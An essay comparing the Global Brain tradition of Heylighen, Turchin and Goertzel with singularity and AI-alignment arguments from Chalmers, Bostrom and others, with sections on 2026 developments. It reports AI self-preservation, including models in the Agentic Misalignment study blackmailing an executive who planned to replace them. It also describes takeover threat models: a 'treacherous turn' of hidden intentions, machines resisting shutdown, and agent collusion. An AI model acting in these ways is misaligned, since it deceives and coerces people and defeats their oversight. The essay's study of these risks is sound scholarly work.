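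Sandberg objects that Kurzweil let computing resources grow on a fixed schedule. If better knowledge also made those resources grow faster, which seems likely, Kurzweil's equations would reach infinity as well. Sandberg, much like Heylighen, takes a mathematical singularity as a sign that the model is about to stop applying. He does not think anything real would become infinite.

### The people in both circles

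Heylighen and Goertzel made contact in 1996 and founded the Global Brain Group. According to Heylighen, most of the active researchers on the subject joined, including Turchin, Peter Russell, Mayer-Kress, Stock and the French futurologist Joël de Rosnay. De Rosnay had independently conceived of a planetary organism similar to Turchin's and called it the cybiont. The group had a mailing list, GBRAIN-L, and held its first workshop in 2001.

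This is good evidence of contact among people who already believed in some form of global brain. It is much weaker evidence of contact with other singularity thinkers, since Heylighen's list of members does not include Vinge, Kurzweil or Yudkowsky. Goertzel is the main exception. He came to the subject as an AI designer, with algorithms for a global-scale intelligent computer system. He later argued with Yudkowsky on SL4, the mailing list Yudkowsky had started for discussing the singularity, and for a time directed research at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. He could easily have passed ideas from one circle to the other, but most of what he is known to have passed on is disagreement, including a 2015 critique of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

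The SL4 mailing list grew out of transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome human biological limits. An older list, run by the Extropians, the group around the philosopher Max More, was a centre of transhumanist discussion in the 1990s. Subscribers to either list could have read the project's website, which was large and free, but this would show influence only if someone also took up one of the project's ideas. The firmest evidence that a transhumanist did so comes later, from Sandberg.

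Sandberg, who was already writing about the singularity as a transhumanist in the 1990s, cited Turchin's book and Heylighen in his 2010 survey. He also repeated the advice not to take models of the singularity too literally, crediting a 1997 text that is almost certainly Heylighen's page. But he was more hopeful about the models than Heylighen, who had called them metaphors to stimulate reflection. Sandberg valued them because they force people to state their assumptions.

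Sandberg's survey distinguishes nine meanings of "singularity". He put Turchin and Heylighen with Teilhard under "phase transition", a shift to new forms of organisation that may include a new metasystem level. He put Kurzweil under accelerating change, Good and Yudkowsky under the intelligence explosion, and Vinge under the prediction horizon, beyond which nobody can foresee events. He attributed another meaning, the point at which progress begins to slow, to the Extropians' FAQ. His three main groupings did not include phase transition. Sandberg, a well-read transhumanist, therefore knew the project's work by 2010 but treated it as a minor branch of the subject.

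### Kurzweil

Kurzweil had much closer ties to the transhumanists than to the project. In the acknowledgments to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he thanks More, Moravec and Damien Broderick, an Australian writer on the singularity, for reviewing the book's scientific content. He does not thank Turchin, Heylighen or Goertzel.

The reading list in Kurzweil's 1999 book runs to hundreds of titles and includes Vinge's essay, Russell's *The Global Brain* and Stock's *Metaman*, so he had at least come across the idea of a global brain. It also includes Barrow and Tipler, but not Teilhard, Turchin or Heylighen. Kurzweil recommended the websites of the Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association, but not Principia Cybernetica's. A list this long proves little about what he took from any one title, but it suggests that whatever he knew of the Global Brain came from the popular books by Russell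 and Stock, who also belonged to Heylighen's group, and not from the project's own writings.

Kurzweil most resembles Turchin and the Manifesto in his history of the universe. He divides it into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, technology, the merger of human technology with human intelligence, and an epoch in which "the universe wakes up". Turchin also described stages leading from simple matter through brains to technology, and the Manifesto also ended with an integrated humanity taking control of the universe. But Turchin's stages are levels of control, while Kurzweil mostly names his epochs after whatever carries the process at the time. Kurzweil's list does not depend on the idea of a metasystem transition, and he could have assembled it from any general history of evolution and computing.

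Kurzweil's awakening universe also sounds like Teilhard, and critics often pair the two men. Wiley (2017), in *Theologies of Information*, did so in an essay on Teilhard, Kurzweil and the coming singularity. Such comparisons show that their ideas are similar, but not that Kurzweil read Teilhard. The two also differ on timing. Teilhard allowed several million years for humanity to converge, while Kurzweil predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Heylighen thought exact dates of this sort were hardly worth debating.

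Kurzweil mentions Goertzel, after Yudkowsky, in an endnote to *The Singularity Is Near* about making AI friendly to human beings. In the note, he describes the AI system Goertzel was then building but does not mention the Global Brain.

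## Why the Global Brain view parted from alignment

Kurzweil's endnote concerned how to make a powerful AI friendly to people, a problem that Global Brain researchers mostly did not work on. They did not expect a single machine to become so capable that its goals would determine humanity's future. Heylighen gave his reasons in 2012, in one of 26 responses to an article on the singularity by the philosopher David Chalmers.

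### The exchange with Chalmers

Chalmers argued in three steps. People will build human-level AI, and that AI will lead to AI above the human level. In the last step, the intelligence explosion, this will lead to AI as far beyond the smartest people as they are beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, barring a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build successors.

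Heylighen replied that intelligence needs a body and an environment, so a program confined to a computer could not become superintelligent by thinking alone. He also argued that programmers cannot give a machine values simply by specifying them, because values depend on a rich environment. In his view, a machine without values would lack something it needed to keep improving.

His third argument was that self-improvement levels off. Turchin invented the supercompiler, a type of program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster and can also rewrite itself. Suppose the first rewrite doubles its speed, the second multiplies it by 1.3 and the third by 1.1. The supercompiler is then 2.86 times as fast as it was originally, and progress stalls because little waste is left to remove.

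In *The Singularity*, his reply to the commentators, Chalmers pointed out that he had defined his series differently, so that each generation exceeds the last by at least a fixed amount, however small. He was answering the American computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had objected that shrinking gains approach a limit, but the point applies equally to the supercompiler. The table shows how much difference a minimum gain makes, using 10% per rewrite for illustration.

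| Rewrite | Total speed in Heylighen's example | Total speed if no gain falls below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 2.86 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 2.86 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 2.86 | 252 |

A definition cannot show that real machines would keep making such gains. To argue that they would, Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. He thought his case might depend largely on this thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. The thesis needs evidence, because the supercompiler shows that a machine can improve itself and still run out of improvements. The supercompiler does not refute the thesis, since a faster supercompiler only finds the same savings sooner, while Chalmers expected more intelligent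 designers to find new methods.

Chalmers replied that if bodies and culture matter, engineers can provide them, either by putting the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems or by simulating its surroundings. He thought this also answered Heylighen's claim that a machine would lack values, since Heylighen's only reason for it was that values require a rich environment. The reply is good over the centuries Chalmers had in mind, but weaker as a defence of a sudden takeoff, because a machine that learns from experiments and conversations has to wait for them to happen, however fast it thinks.

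Chalmers counted Heylighen among about seven wholehearted sceptics. This is fair under Chalmers's definition of a singularity, which requires each generation of intelligent systems to create a more intelligent one. But Heylighen did expect another kind of singularity. In *Return to Eden*, Heylighen (2013) predicted a superhuman intelligence "distributed across all people and artifacts" and thought it likely within a few decades, sooner than Chalmers was willing to commit to.

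### Where each side saw the danger

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that a capable system with the wrong goals could be catastrophic, so its makers must get the goals right beforehand. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supports this with two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants, so a machine would not become benevolent just by becoming more intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals. A machine built to make paperclips would therefore have reason to take the resources people live on and to stop them from switching it off.

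The makers of a superintelligent machine might not get a chance to correct it. Vinge had already doubted that people could confine such a machine. Bostrom added that it might hide its intentions, cooperating while it is weak and acting on its real goals once it is strong enough, which he called a "treacherous turn". Stating the right goals is also difficult. Bostrom gave the example of a machine that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into constant smiles.

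Heylighen listed four main dangers on the way to the Global Brain: failures that cascade through a highly connected network, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, the loss of human abilities through a passive life, and a conservative backlash against rapid change. A machine with harmful goals of its own was not among them. His precautions included a "global immune system". On the website of his Global Brain Institute in Brussels, Heylighen calls the scenario "fundamentally optimistic" and offers it as a counterweight to predictions of doom, including those about superintelligent robots.

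He expected the finished system to be "omnibenevolent", aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. This is the weakest part of the scenario, because a network that solves problems for people who disagree has to favour some of them over others. His earlier work on free riders also had not shown what would keep a single planetary group cooperative.

Bostrom considered networks too. He named collective superintelligence as one of three forms of superintelligence, alongside much faster minds and qualitatively better ones. He defined it as a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system, and he thought it would do best on problems that can be split into parts. He discussed the idea that the Internet might "wake up", but he expected better networks mainly to help people solve problems, including how to build machine intelligence,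 which he thought had much greater potential. He also noted that a society with more collective intelligence need not be wiser.

### Goertzel and open-ended intelligence

In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) accepted more of Bostrom's argument than Heylighen did. He agreed that superintelligence is very likely possible, that self-improving machines are a likely route to it, and that a machine free to rewrite itself would probably drift from its original goals. He disagreed that this would quite likely end the human race.

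He complained that Bostrom kept treating the possible as likely. Thermodynamics, he wrote, also allows a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, but nobody plans for it. He argued that the orthogonality thesis covers all possible minds, while the AI systems people build will grow out of human teaching and society.

Goertzel traced much of the alarm to treating minds as reward-maximizers, systems that choose whatever action scores highest on a fixed measure. He preferred open-ended intelligence, a concept David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas had developed at the Global Brain Institute. They define it as a process in which "a distributed population of interacting heterogeneous agents" reaches progressively higher levels of coordination, with no preset goal. Their examples include slime moulds, beehives and human societies. Goertzel compared the process to the way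 children develop fundamentally different interests as well as getting better at the old ones. He thought a machine that kept its first goal forever could not develop in this way and would probably lose to rivals that could.

This last argument is not very reassuring. On Goertzel's account, the winners would be systems concerned only with creating the most powerful successors, and people would have no more reason to trust them than to trust a paperclip maker. Goertzel himself wanted some protection. In the 2012 symposium, he had proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would stop anyone from building more advanced AI until people understood the risks better. Chalmers doubted that it would work, because a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time the nanny was ready, someone would probably have built a more intelligent ordinary AI.

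The alignment side can also reply that its argument does not depend on a perfect maximizer. Resources and survival are usually useful to any system that pursues a goal persistently and competently, even if its goals later change. Bostrom also anticipated the objection that a superintelligent machine would know better than to paralyse people's faces. He wrote that the machine might understand that its makers had not meant this, but would still pursue the goal they had given it. A safe machine therefore has to care about human values as well as understand them.

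### Heylighen on language models

Large language models made this distinction matter in practice, because they learned a great deal about human values without anyone writing those values down as rules. Heylighen took up the subject in a March 2026 post in his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*, on why language models are not sentient and why this matters for existential risk. He gave a much fuller argument that August in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026).

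Heylighen agrees with Yudkowsky that human values are too complex to program. In his account, living things have values because they must keep themselves alive, and natural selection eliminated those that chose badly. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is using taste to judge whether the berry is poisonous, instead of finding out by eating it. Campbell called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors". A language model has no such evolutionary history. It takes its goals from its users, and it would do nothing to restore its electricity if the supply failed. Heylighen concludes that it has no motive to dominate or exterminate anyone.

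He thinks a model nevertheless absorbs values along with knowledge, because the texts it learns from express both. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will produce a likely continuation, and very few authors have written that killing innocent people is OK. By the same reasoning, a model asked to maximise paperclip production will not suggest human flesh as a raw material.

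Heylighen also argues that a machine devoted to a single goal could not cope with the real world. An answer of 500 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, has 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. A chess game with 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns can be played in 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, ways. No computer could check them all, so an intelligent system needs a way to pick out what is relevant. AI researchers call this the frame problem. People judge relevance with a great variety of values, and language models have learned to imitate them. A machine that judged every option only by its effect on paperclip production would not have that variety of values to guide it.

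Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, because chess programs pursue a single goal and beat every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games. He is right that perfect maximization is impossible, but a dangerous machine would only have to outdo the people trying to stop it. He could fairly answer that the world, unlike chess, has no fixed rules.

Heylighen's account of training also omits a step. He describes models that learn to predict text and then learn from human approval, but developers also train models by trial and error to complete tasks, which rewards whatever works. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 leading models access to a fictional company's email, and some of the models blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. The experiment shows that a model can act to preserve itself without having evolved a drive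 to survive, though not how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenario to leave few other options. Heylighen mentions that an AI might blackmail its user's boss, and trusts that developers can prevent it with guardrails.

He is more worried about models that please their users too much, and cites cases in which chatbots encouraged people's delusions or suicidal thoughts. These resemble the "psychological parasites" he warned of in 2013.

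### The two views against the record of 2026

Heylighen wrote in 2012 that stand-alone AI had made little spectacular progress, which is no longer true. In *Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If all the agents ran throughout, their combined running time was about 100 years. A month before that report, Heylighen had accepted that AI was achieving impressive results in mathematics, but he called mathematics a "closed-world domain" and wrote that agents still did significantly worse than people on open-ended research.

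Driving is a better test of his view because it happens in a real environment among other people. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Engineers supplied the bodies and surroundings that Heylighen thought necessary, as Chalmers had said they could. The cars can still misjudge unusual situations. California barred them from freeways that month after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

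Heylighen has partly changed his mind, and now says that language models show remarkable intelligence and may already exceed people by some measures. He still thinks that feelings require a vulnerable, self-maintaining body, and that discovering new things requires contact with the world. He still expects self-improvement to level off, because a machine cannot learn new facts about the world by working on itself. But a laboratory can keep supplying its models with new data and experiments, so the supercompiler is a poor guide to how far they will improve.

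The strongest evidence for the Global Brain view is that the models learned their abilities from the writing of an enormous number of people, as his theory would lead one to expect. Vasilaki's *In Dialogue with Intelligence* (2025) goes further and treats language models as collective human knowledge that dialogue brings out. Vasilaki draws on extended conversations with ChatGPT, which illustrate this view but cannot test it against others.

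### Copies and collectives

Navier–Stokes was also a group achievement, but the group fits some of the project's concepts better than others. It consisted of thousands of copies of one model, with a program dividing up the work. This fits Turchin's metasystem transition well, since the copies are similar systems under common control. It is a poor fit for the Global Brain, which is supposed to include people and their shared knowledge, and for open-ended intelligence, which requires different kinds of agents and has no goal set in advance.

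Heylighen expects people and AI to compensate for one another's limitations. Copies of the same model share their limitations, so if one makes a systematic mistake, the others will probably make it too. Computer-checked proofs catch such mistakes in mathematics, but most subjects have no equivalent.

Even a network that includes people might not stay balanced. Goertzel discusses an objection from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who argued that machines can use far more of the computing power available in matter than brains can, so a hybrid of the two must either limit its machines or become almost entirely machine. Goertzel answers that people have not made ants or bacteria obsolete. But ants have no say in what people do, and the Global Brain was supposed to give people a part in its thinking.

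Some recent writers have combined the collective view with concern about alignment. The American philosopher Susan Schneider, who also took part in the 2012 symposium, argues that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain network. She describes an "AI Megasystem Control Problem", in which separately owned AI services organise themselves into larger, opaque systems that the usual alignment techniques cannot control. Each service might then behave as its maker intended while the larger system did not. The American economist Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in 2020 that AI depends on the uncredited work of many people. Weyl returned to the collective view in a talk in November 2025.

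Safety researchers have also begun to study groups of AI systems. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent has it. It proposes keeping such agents in controlled markets with audits and reputations, a more specific plan than Heylighen's global immune system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Collusion is the hardest for Heylighen's theory to handle, because the agents cooperate successfully at the expense of people outside the group.
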